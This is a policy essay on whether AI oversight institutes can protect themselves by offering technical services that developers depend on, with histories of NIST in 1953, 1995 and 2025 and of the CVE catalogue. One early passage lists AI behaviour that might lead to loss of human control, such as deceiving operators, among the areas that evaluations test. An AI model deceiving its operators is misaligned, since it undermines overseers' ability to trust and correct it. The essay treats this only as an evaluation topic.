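# Technical services that industry depends on as protection for AI oversight bodies

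## How a technical service might protect an oversight body

An AI institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models and develops ways to measure them, usually without the power to block a release. Britain set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 ("the UK institute"). Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It has changed its name twice, most recently in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or "the US centre").

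The US centre is an example of how exposed such a body can be. The executive branch created it, its yearly budget is small, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In 2025 Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described it as established only on a temporary basis. In June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre therefore lacked a statutory footing, which is a law that sets out a body's existence and duties so that a president or minister alone cannot end them. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for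 AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division without a permanent leader.

One proposed way to protect an AI oversight body is for it to provide a technical service that the companies it tests need and cannot readily get elsewhere. Those companies would then have their own reason to defend it. The protection works if the body continues to exist and keeps its staff and budget. Whether it is worth doing depends on whether the body stays independent, meaning that it can choose what to test, reach unwelcome findings and publish them.

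### The services on offer

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government listed four early areas for its new institute: capabilities that help people do harm, such as assistance with cybercrime or biological weapons; effects on society; the strength of safeguards; and behaviour that might lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators. Evaluation before a model's public release, called pre-deployment testing, is the most immediately useful to a developer, who can still fix what the testers find. It also causes the most friction, because it falls in the weeks before a launch.

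A standard is an agreed specification or method of measurement, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. If two developers each report that their model gives little help to a novice attacker, but they measure "help" differently, a buyer learns almost nothing from the reports. An agreed method lets the buyer compare them.

None of this is regulation. The UK government stated that its institute was "not a regulator", that it would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. Information-sharing would be voluntary. A developer may ignore the institute's findings or stop taking part.

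### The argument for protection

The mechanism comes from economists and political scientists who mostly described it as a problem. Most people gain a little from an AI institute and would never hear that it had closed, but a developer that relied on its tests would know at once. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that voters learn about a policy only as far as their own stake justifies the effort, so a small loss to each of millions goes unnoticed. But a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten enemies who will work to elect someone else. Parties need votes and money, and an industry with a great deal at stake can provide both.

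Stigler also noted that every firm in an industry benefits from a successful campaign whether or not it helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. He conjectured that concentrated industries overcome this problem more easily. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so by this reasoning they should be quick to organise in defence of a threatened institute, provided that they want to defend it.

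*The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, covers the remaining step, from lobbying to lasting protection. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) contrasts this scheme with its main rival. In what Wilson called "client politics", a small group benefits and everyone else pays a little. His model case is the US Pension Office. After the Civil War, the leading veterans' organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, pressed Congress for more generous pensions. In 1879 Congress backdated pensions to the day of a veteran's discharge, and in 1890 it dropped the requirement that a disability come from military service. By 1891 the Office had more than 6,000 officials, and its commissioner called it the largest executive bureau in the world.

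Wilson concluded from such cases that, short of a crisis or scandal, a single group that cares intensely about a programme can generally hold off critics who care only mildly. The American constitution makes this easier, because abolishing a programme takes new legislation, which must pass every stage the original law did, now against the opposition of an organised client group. Wilson considered the federal poverty programmes of the 1960s an almost unique exception, and cutting those took the sustained attention of a determined president.

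An AI institute may lack this protection. Wilson's hurdles protect a body when abolishing it requires a law. If an executive decision created the body, another can end it, and its supporters in the legislature cannot save it by doing nothing. They have to vote to fund it or write it into law. In Britain, the hurdles are lower still because the government usually has a majority in Parliament.

Legislators sometimes defend a body because it is useful. In the weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, his pledge to repeal his predecessor's AI order put the US centre's work in doubt. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, who praised the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement laboratory, because "it provides services for all entities of government".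 Rounds was talking about services to other public bodies, so his remark suggests that usefulness wins support but doesn't show that AI companies had lobbied.

### The argument from capture

Stigler drew a much darker lesson from the same mechanism. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists of his day often criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator founded in 1887, for favouring the railroads. Stigler thought this about as sensible as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, a commission serves whoever supports it politically and would change only if that support changed. If AI developers are an institute's only reliable defenders, its managers have good reason, even without being asked, to avoid any test that might drive one of them away.

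This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. His evidence only partly supported his conclusion. American truck weight limits in the early 1930s did follow the railroads' interests. States tended to set tighter limits where rail hauls were short and trucks competed hardest, and Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds for a truck serving one railway station but only 7,000 for a truck serving two or more. By his own account, Stigler's statistics on occupational licensing were weak. A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's faults. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson thought capture theory was misguided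 and sent students into government agencies to test it.

Both arguments appear in a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. He concluded, "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Olney defended an oversight body on industry's behalf, as the protective argument predicts, but he did so because it did so little. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn against reading too much into the letter. It records one interested man's forecast and does not prove that the commission behaved as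 he expected.

Carpenter and Moss want a stricter standard of proof for capture in general. They argue that anyone claiming capture must give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They also distinguish the older idea of capture, in which established firms use rules to keep out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for an institute whose tests take up developers' time and embarrass them. But because their definition requires intent by the industry, it does not cover an institute that quietly drops a test because its director fears for next year's budget, when no company has said a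 word. That institute has still lost some of its independence, so independence needs to be monitored separately from capture.

Industry might still want to capture an oversight body that has no legal powers. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a commentary written about a year after the body was set up, treated its lack of regulatory powers as resolving most, though not all, of the author's political-economy concerns. Stigler's theory partly supports this, since the industries he describes want the state to use coercion on their behalf: taxes to fund subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on competing products, and fixed prices. Olney, however, wanted only the appearance of supervision, which a voluntary testing body can supply as well as a regulator can.

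### Protection by reputation

Some agencies have kept both their position and their independence. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) opens with Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, who in 1905 won control of the national forest reserves over the opposition of the Speaker of the House. Pinchot had persuaded much of the press that nobody else had his bureau's expertise, and had won the support of groups with little in common, including women's clubs, the Sierra Club, the National Board of Trade and western ranchers' organisations. He then charged logging, mining and ranching interests fees that the 1905 act had not contemplated. He could risk offending the ranchers because he did not depend on their support alone.

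Carpenter argues that this kind of autonomy requires both services that politicians can't get elsewhere and support from many different kinds of groups. He contrasts this with the Interior Department, perhaps the weakest agency of the period, which ran Civil War pensions at the bidding of congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic. Its Pension Office, which Wilson also describes, survived and grew enormous, but it could not refuse anyone for long, because when officials turned down a claim, Congress would pass a special act to grant it. An AI institute supported only by a few developers would have the unique service but not the varied support, and would probably end up like the Pension Office, surviving but unable to turn its supporters down.

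### Four sources of dependence

How much a company would miss an oversight body depends on why the company needs it. The strongest reason is a legal requirement. If the law forbids a company to sell or operate a product without certification, a formal finding that the product meets set requirements, the company cannot do without the certifier, even if it resents the inspections. This dependence also gives the company a strong motive to influence the certifier. By 1952, Wilson noted, Americans needed a licence for more than 75 occupations, and the people awarding the licences typically came from the occupation itself. In aviation, Boeing's own employees did part of the certification work on the 737 MAX, an airliner that later had two fatal crashes. The UK institute has no say over releases, so companies do not depend on it in this way.

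Industry can also depend on an oversight body for its unique knowledge or equipment. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when the developer Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only non-American body given access to assess it. Within a week the institute published a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. The warning suggests the institute is skilled, but it was only a mild test of its independence, since Anthropic had already said that the model was dangerous. The institute also depends on developers, because without the power to demand a model, it has to keep the developer willing to give it access.

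A shared reference, such as a unit of measurement or a common numbering system for software flaws, works only if everyone uses it. A competitor could copy the catalogue of software flaws and still have little to offer until the rest of the industry switched to the copy. An AI testing method could become hard to replace in the same way, but only after it was widely adopted.

The last source is credibility with buyers, insurers or courts. Brookings argued that rushing models to market without adequate review scares customers away. A developer's own assurance is also worth less to a customer than an outsider's. In this one case the company's interest and the public's seem to coincide, because a tester that never finds fault has little credibility. They coincide only as long as outsiders can tell a rigorous test from a lenient one, which Olney was counting on the public being unable to do.

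### A company's choice in numbers

A simple model illustrates when a company would defend the body. Let *b* be the value of the service to the company, *s* the part of that value that another supplier, public or private, would provide, and *c* the burden of being overseen, in delay, staff time and unwelcome publicity. If the body closes, the company loses *b*, regains *s* and avoids *c*. Its net loss is *b* − *s* − *c*, and in this model it defends the body when that figure is positive.

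| Situation | *b* | *s* | *c* | Net loss if the body closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, light oversight | 10 | 0 | 3 | +7: defends it |
| Good substitute, light oversight | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1: prefers closure |
| No substitute, oversight that constrains | 10 | 0 | 12 | −2: prefers closure |
| Good substitute, oversight softened | 10 | 8 | 1 | +1: defends it |

In the second row, the body loses its defender because another supplier has begun to sell most of the same service, even though the body's tests are as good as in the first row and no more of a nuisance. The third row shows that even a monopoly on the service will not win support for oversight that burdens the company by more than the service is worth. The bottom row shows how the body can be captured, since a director who cannot remove the substitute can still reduce *c* by dropping the tests that annoy the company. The calculation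 leaves out the cost of lobbying and the temptation to let rivals do it, so real support will be weaker than the table suggests.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter calculate a regulation's value to the public by subtracting its costs, *K*, and the harm done by capture, *C*, from its benefits, *B*. If the result falls below a threshold for what is worth having, capture is "strong", and the regulation should be reformed, replaced or abolished. If it stays above, capture is "weak", and the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. By the same reasoning, some softening by an AI institute may be acceptable if it helps the institute survive, but not if the tests it drops to lower the company's *c* supplied most of the public's *B*.

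No formula can determine in advance where that point lies, but the history of bodies that already survive by providing a technical service can help. For each body, it matters who depended on the service and for what, whether a substitute was available, and who paid. A user fee, which regulated companies pay to fund the body that reviews their products, shields the body from a legislature's cuts and ties its income to its clients. It also matters how those clients acted when the body was threatened, which may differ a good deal from what one would expect from their interests, and what the body could still test, find and publish afterwards.

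## The US measurement laboratory under threat in 1953, 1995 and 2025

The US centre is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress set up in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed in 1988. Even companies that have never dealt with NIST rely on its measurements, so it is about the best available case for the idea that a technical service protects the body supplying it. In 1953 a new commerce secretary forced out the Bureau's director over an unwelcome finding. In 1995 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. In 2025 a new administration cut NIST's staff and proposed cutting its budget by more than a quarter.

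### Calibration, reference materials and traceability

NIST calibrates its customers' best instruments by comparing each one with a more accurate instrument and recording the difference. It also sells standard reference materials, which are samples whose properties it has carefully measured. A steelworks can run a NIST alloy sample through its own analyser, and if the result differs from the certificate, the analyser probably needs adjusting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies, Services, Procedures, and Fees* describes NIST as the central basis of the country's complete and consistent system of measurement.

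The system depends on traceability. According to NIST, a measurement is traceable to a national standard only if an unbroken chain of comparisons connects the two and every comparison has a stated uncertainty, so sending one instrument to NIST is not enough.

A factory might check car batteries with a voltmeter. The voltmeter drifts, so once a year a technician compares it with a steadier instrument, which the factory sends to a commercial calibration laboratory. That laboratory compares the instrument with its own reference standard, which it sends to NIST from time to time. NIST compares the standard with a voltage that it produces from superconducting junctions. This voltage depends only on the number of junctions, a microwave frequency and two constants of nature. In the 1950s the top of the chain was a set of electrochemical cells, and Walter Hamer, the chemist who looked after them,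 also ran the section that tested car batteries.

Errors accumulate along the calibration chain. If the links are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual uncertainties. Suppose NIST's comparison is uncertain by 1 part in a million, the commercial laboratory's by 5 and the factory's own by 20. The voltmeter's reading is then uncertain by √(1² + 5² + 20²), or about 20.6 parts in a million. If NIST's uncertainty grew fivefold, the total would rise only to about 21.2, a change nobody at the factory would notice.

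The factory is two steps removed from NIST and may not know that it depends on it. A complete break in the chain would eventually hurt the factory, but a slow decline at NIST would first affect calibration firms and makers of precision instruments, so they are the most likely to protest and defend the laboratory. Even they have some alternative, because other countries run national measurement laboratories and an American firm could in principle send its standards abroad, at more cost and with more delay.

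Popularity with customers does not necessarily bring in money either. In 1953 a review committee noted that the Bureau charged little for its reference samples compared with their worth, and that the proceeds went to the Treasury (report summarised in *The Kelly Committee*, Physics Today).

Calibration is also unlikely to offend anyone, because NIST treats a calibration report as the customer's property and gives copies to others only if federal law requires it or the customer asks in writing. In the terms of the earlier model, such a customer has a large *b* and a *c* close to zero. *c* is much higher for a developer that does not want an evaluation of its AI made public. The Bureau's closest equivalent to such an evaluation was its testing of commercial products, which led to its director's dismissal.

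### 1953: a worthless battery additive

Product testing made up only about 1 percent of the Bureau's spending in 1952, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history. Tests for regulators cost $25,000. Since 1919 these tests had included battery additives (powders and liquids that supposedly revived dead batteries). The Bureau had never found one that helped, and in 1931 it said so in a circular that named no brands.

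Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, objected that his additive, AD-X2, was different. The Bureau's chemists found that, apart from water and traces of impurities, it consisted of sodium and magnesium sulfates, the ingredients of Glauber's salt and Epsom salts. Ritchie nevertheless had many satisfied customers. When a discharged lead-acid battery stands idle, fine crystals of lead sulfate on its plates grow into a hard mass that the acid can barely penetrate. Slow charging, with periods of discharge in between, will often restore the battery even without an additive. Sellers of additives recommended this treatment, so a customer who followed the instructions might get a working battery and credit the powder.

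Only a comparison with untreated batteries could settle the matter. Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, arranged one in 1952, adapting a procedure that Ritchie had supplied. Staff numbered the batteries and treated a random half with AD-X2. Only Astin had the key, so the scientists taking measurements did not know which batteries had been treated. Ritchie had an observer in the laboratory, and a panel that included his own people later inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The Bureau reported that the additive had no beneficial effect.

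Ritchie rejected the result because of a dispute about when to draw off acid and replace it with water. AD-X2 made the acid slightly denser, so under his rule the staff might have diluted the treated batteries and left the others alone, which would have spoiled the comparison. The Bureau raised the density threshold for dilution and planned to handle all the batteries on a charging line the same way. Astin believed Ritchie had agreed to this, but nobody had put it in writing.

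A rival test then made the science look evenly divided. In December 1952 the Senate Small Business Committee issued a press release in which its consultant declared that experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had vindicated AD-X2. The MIT researchers had reached no conclusion about the additive's commercial value, and they had used very dilute acid, found only in a nearly dead battery. When the Bureau repeated their experiments, it could confirm only one of eight effects, smaller bubbles during charging, which made no practical difference to a motorist.

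By then Ritchie had found more powerful allies. His distributors had persuaded 28 senators and one congressman to write to the Bureau. In January 1953 Sinclair Weeks, a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers, became commerce secretary. He sat on the board of a company that believed AD-X2 had revived one of its batteries. His assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, investigated the affair with close help from Ritchie and stopped the Bureau from distributing information on battery additives. On 24 March Sheaffer asked Astin to resign. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough, because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place".

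Scientists led the protest. The Federation of American Scientists and the American Physical Society issued statements in early April, many newspapers attacked Weeks, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) describes how Astin defended the Bureau's values before some 500 physicists on 1 May. The most effective pressure was probably more private. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, and its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to do so unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, one day before the resignation was due to take effect, and reinstated Astin permanently in August.

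Industry played a smaller part. In its account of the protests, NIST describes no campaign by the companies that used the Bureau's calibrations. Some leaders of industrial research did help, including Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who chaired a review of the whole Bureau. But they took part through the Academy and the scientific societies, not as representatives of the Bureau's customers.

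Battery makers had the most direct interest, because Ritchie's dealers were reconditioning old batteries and selling them cheaply. In 1950 the makers' trade association had asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, to act against him. The makers' support damaged the Bureau. A staff member of the Senate committee concluded that AD-X2 must work because the battery makers opposed it. Ritchie's scientific consultant suggested that the Bureau's links with manufacturers had left it psychologically unable to give the product a fair trial. An AI institute whose findings suited large developers and hurt a small rival could face the same suspicion even if its tests were good.

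The military was the customer with the most to lose. It supplied 80 percent of the Bureau's budget in fiscal year 1952, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. The head of the Bureau's weapons work warned the acting director that resignations over Astin would set back the country's guided missile programme. It is hard to judge how much this warning influenced Weeks, but it was more concrete than any threat from a calibration customer.

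### What the Bureau lost after Astin's return

In its October 1953 report, the Academy's committee called the Bureau's battery testing excellent and found adequate evidence for the Bureau's position that AD-X2 had no merit. The report settled the scientific question but had little other effect. The Post Office had already cancelled its fraud order blocking Ritchie's mail. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against him in 1956, and he stayed in business. As far as NIST's historians could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing the Bureau's publications about battery additives.

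To keep the Bureau out of politics, Kelly's committee recommended that the commerce secretary take charge of non-technical policy on product tests, leaving the director responsible for the technical side. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. Astin had kept his job without retracting anything, and his standing among scientists had risen, but the Bureau no longer did the kind of work that had produced the unwelcome finding. A laboratory that calibrates instruments without judging products makes fewer enemies, but it is also less help to people deciding whether to buy a product such as a battery additive.

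The Bureau lost its weapons work in the same year, when the government moved four divisions with about 2,000 employees, or about 40 percent of the staff, to the armed forces. Physics Today's *NBS Loses Four Divisions* (1953) reported that these divisions had accounted for more than half of a $50 million budget. A standing committee of outside scientists had recommended the move in 1952, before Weeks took office, which suggests that it was not a punishment. Kelly's committee agreed with the recommendation because secret military projects were crowding the laboratories and drawing staff away from measurement. The AD-X2 affair may have hastened the transfer.

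Military money had also hidden a decline in the Bureau's core work. Lee DuBridge, a member of Kelly's committee, thought that large sums from the Defense Department had kept the public and Congress from noticing that the basic programmes were short of funds. Congress's direct appropriation for those programmes fell from about $8.7 million in 1950 to $6 million in 1954. The committee said that an industrial society needed the best possible Bureau, and asked Congress to restore the 1950 level of work within two years. In 1955 Physics Today listed the request to restore the work among the few recommendations that had gone unheeded. The direct appropriation eventually grew after the Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1957.

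### 1995: two agencies and a grant programme

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in the 1994 election and set out to shrink the government. One of their first targets was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on scientific and technical questions. It had 190 employees, a budget of about $22 million and a governing board split equally between the two parties, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) article *On the Edge* (1995). Congress ended its funding in 1995.

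OTA was useful to Congress, which closed it. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* notes that a congressional committee had requested every one of its projects. But control of the committees had changed, and many of the chairmen who had asked for its reports had probably just lost their posts. The public could also read the reports, but no company needed one to make or sell anything. The board's careful balance did little to protect OTA either. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes a lasting partisan divide over OTA, with Republicans still citing a 1984 accusation that it had leaked sensitive information about missile defence.

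OTA's small size did not help it either. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the legislative branch's $2.4 billion budget, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Closing OTA supplied about a ninth of that cut.

OTA was hard to revive after it closed because Congress's research service, its audit office and the National Academies had taken over some of its work. The House included $6 million in a fiscal year 2020 bill to begin reviving OTA, but the final version dropped the money and increased the audit office's funding by $40 million. A consulting study for Congress had not evaluated revival because the audit office had been building up its own technology assessments since 2002, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) explains.

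In 1995, Dick Chrysler, a Michigan Republican, proposed a bill to abolish the Commerce Department and try to sell NIST's laboratories to a private owner who intended to do substantially the same work (AIP 1995). The bill complicates the argument that industry's dependence on a technical service protects the public body that provides it. Chrysler evidently accepted that somebody should continue the laboratories' work, but he saw no need for the government to own them. Companies that depend on a service may be content with a private owner who maintains its quality.

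The House passed two bills to eliminate the Department of Commerce, in October and November, but the Senate passed neither, according to the Congressional Research Service (1996). Even the House gave the department about 83 percent of its previous budget and preserved the laboratories' core research in both its authorisation and appropriations bills, as AIP noted at the time.

It is unclear whether the laboratories' customers brought this about. There is plenty of evidence that companies used the laboratories, but not much that they lobbied for them. NIST did tell Congress about its customers. When a House subcommittee voted in February 1995 to take back $46.6 million of NIST's current funding, more than twice OTA's yearly budget, NIST replied that the cut would damage the full range of industries that depended on it. In May 1996, after the votes on abolition, a House subcommittee heard witnesses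 on the laboratories' role in measurement and standards, according to AIP. But businesses showed little attachment to the parent department. The index to the Congressional Record's *Department of Commerce* entries for 1995 lists an article with "Business Sheds Few Tears" in its headline.

Comparing NIST's core laboratories with its Advanced Technology Program is more revealing than comparing them with OTA. The program shared the cost of early-stage research with companies, so it had the concentrated clients that Stigler and Wilson would expect to fight for it. AIP's *NIST's Advanced Technology Program Close to Death in the House* (1995) reports that House appropriators voted in June 1995 to phase it out, and that on the same day the House Science Committee authorised the core laboratories without it. An amendment to allow new projects failed by 223 votes to 204. John Kasich, the House budget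 chairman, displayed a chart of eight large technology companies that had received Commerce grants, and said, "I don't like corporate welfare."

The laboratories and the grant programme belonged to the same agency and faced the same House majority in the same summer, so their place in government, timing and party control cannot explain why that majority spared the laboratories and attacked the grant programme. Size is not a convincing explanation either, because the House was willing to target large programmes as well as small ones. In February it had voted to take back $107 million from the grant programme, nearly five times OTA's entire budget.

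A firm that loses a grant can raise the money elsewhere or drop the project, but a firm that loses its reference for the volt has a problem that money alone won't quickly solve. This difference supports the argument from dependence. But legislators could also have treated the laboratories and the grants differently on principle. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fix the standard of weights and measures, so a legislator who believed in small government could consistently fund the laboratories and denounce grants to large corporations. We can't tell these two explanations apart from the 1995 votes.

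The grant programme lasted until 2007, when Congress abolished it and replaced it with a smaller one. In 1999 a Senate committee had even proposed to increase its funding by $23 million, to $226.5 million, according to SSTI (1999). Support from its clients may well have kept it going for those extra years. If so, its history fits Wilson's account of client politics better than the hostile votes of 1995 suggest.

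Procedure explains at least as much of the contrast between NIST and OTA as dependence does. Congress could close OTA by leaving it out of a yearly spending bill. It never repealed the law that created the office, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment* notes, so OTA still exists on paper. Abolishing the Commerce Department required a new law, and 11 House committees had jurisdiction over parts of Chrysler's bill. The department also had a cabinet secretary, Ron Brown, to defend it. According to *Washington News*, supporters of abolition promised savings of $7.7 billion over five years, and Brown replied that it would cost taxpayers about $1.5 billion extra. Wilson thought hurdles like these protected American programmes, and they would have made abolition harder even if no company had cared about NIST.

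### 2025 and 2026: money without staff

Most of those hurdles do not apply when an administration reduces its own workforce. In 2025 the White House encouraged federal employees to resign, dismissed many who were still on probation and ordered agencies to plan large layoffs. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* put its losses that year at about 420 people. By early 2026 the total had passed 700, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). NIST was not a special target, as APS News (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation had lost more than 30 percent of its staff.

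The job losses affected work that companies badly needed. By early 2026, the laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption had lost 89 jobs. Vendors generally need this validation before they can sell encryption products to federal agencies, so their dependence comes from a legal requirement, the strongest of the four sources described earlier. Cybersecurity Dive named three senior people who left in 2025, including the chief of NIST's Computer Security Division and the head of its testing and validation group. It also reported alarm in the technology industry, but this did not prevent the departures.

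House Science Committee Democrats (2025) also protested the firings in a March 2025 letter to NIST's acting director. They argued that Congress had appropriated the money for these salaries and that firing people on this scale violated the Impoundment Control Act, a 1974 law that limits a president's power to withhold funds. They also warned that China would fill any gap NIST left in international standard-setting.

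Congress was much more protective of the budget. For fiscal year 2026 the administration asked for $832 million, 28 percent less than the year before. Congress appropriated $1,184 million, slightly more than the year before, leaving aside local projects that members had added. The laboratories' share fell by only $13.25 million, or 1.5 percent. Leading appropriators in both parties objected to the administration's deep cuts to science in general, according to AIP's *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025), so Congress may have protected NIST for reasons that had little to do with measurement or NIST's customers.

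The next year's figures, from the June slides of NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), are less comfortable for the laboratories.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Industrial services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total without members' local projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

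House appropriators again rejected much of the proposed cut, but all the money they restored went to industrial services. Most of that money pays for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The appropriators gave the laboratories 14 percent less than the year before and $3.8 million less than the administration had requested.

If funding depended on how hard a service is to replace, the appropriators would have done the opposite. A small manufacturer can hire a consultant instead of using a centre, but it has no substitute for the national standard for the volt. The centres, however, operate in every state, and the firms they help know where the help came from, so a member of Congress will hear about it when a centre is in danger. The factory with the voltmeter has no such connection to NIST. Funding here seems to have depended on how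 visible the benefit was to voters and their representatives, which is closer to Stigler's point about political stakes than to any measure of technical need.

Laboratory managers did try to protect the services customers used. The March slides of NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) list measurement services among the activities to protect, along with cybersecurity and emerging technologies. But the decline had begun well before 2025. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), base funding for the Physical Measurement Laboratory, which keeps many of the national standards, fell from above $150 million in 2021 to $140 million in 2025, a drop of at least 7 percent before inflation. This caused far less outcry than in 1953, as one might expect when most people who rely on a standard do so through several intermediaries.

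### Dependence and other explanations

The laboratory survived each time, so there is no case of it closing after companies stopped needing it. That makes it hard to say how much their need protected it. NIST was also old and respected, Congress had given it duties by law, and it belonged to a department that was difficult to abolish. Any of these might have been enough to save it, except probably the law, since OTA also had one and still closed.

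NIST's separate activities had more varied fates, which are only loosely predicted by how much customers depended on each one. Dependence fits the House's choice of laboratories over grants in 1995, but not the loss of encryption staff in 2025 or the rescue of the manufacturing centres in 2026. The 1953 case is stranger, because the Bureau lost its weapons divisions to their own customer, which was the richest and neediest of all. A client that cannot do without a service may decide to take it over, and a security agency that came to rely on an AI institute's tests might do the same.

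The argument is weakest in assuming that companies that need the laboratory will defend it. Companies used NIST's measurements throughout, and in 2025 some of them were openly worried. But the people known to have changed a decision were Bronk in 1953 and the legislators who wrote the budgets in 1995 and 2026. Companies may have lobbied those legislators in private, which would have left little record.

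## The software vulnerability catalogue that nearly lost its funding in 2025

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) is a free, government-funded catalogue that gives each publicly known security flaw its own number. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs it under contract to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2025 CVE's users protested in public, and its funding came through the same night. NIST keeps a second free database, which adds analysis to CVE's entries. Many of the same people depended on that database, but it fell far behind in 2024 and never caught up.

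### How a flaw gets its number

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious message can take over any computer running a certain program. She reports this privately to the company that makes the program. If the company is a CVE Numbering Authority, which means it may issue CVE numbers, it assigns one to the flaw and publishes a short record, usually once it has a patch ready. Otherwise another authority can do so. More than 530 organisations have this role, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They include software vendors, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, and each covers its own area.

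A CVE number lets people who have never dealt with each other refer to the same flaw. Suppose a vendor issues a patch for CVE-2017-0144, a scanner finds 40 office computers with CVE-2017-0144, and a warning arrives that criminals are exploiting CVE-2017-0144. A technician can tell that those 40 computers need that patch urgently. If each source used its own name for the flaw, somebody would first have to work out that the names referred to the same one.

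CVE-2017-0144 was a flaw in Windows file sharing that the WannaCry ransomware used to spread in May 2017. A CVE record describes such a flaw and names the affected software, often only in ordinary prose. NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies each new record within about an hour. Its analysts then add a severity score from 0 to 10, a category for the underlying programming error, links to further information, and a machine-readable list of affected products and versions. A hospital's scanner can use that list to check several thousand machines for the vulnerable versions of Windows and report which machines need the patch.

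According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), NIST has been the only federal source of these lists since December 2024, when CISA stopped making its own, partly because they took so long to produce. Until 2026, NIST also scored every flaw itself, even if the vendor had already supplied a score. Vendors have a reason to play down flaws in their own products, so NIST's score served as an independent check.

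### The warning and the rescue

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice-president, warned the CVE Board, which advises the programme, in a letter that the contract was about to expire. A board member recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025) that the letter leaked almost immediately. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) gave the expiry date as 16 April. eSecurity Planet reported that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that losing CVE would be like "tearing out the card catalog from every library at once".

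Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late that night, after a day of alarm across the industry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025), the $57.8 million agreement already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, so CISA only had to exercise it.

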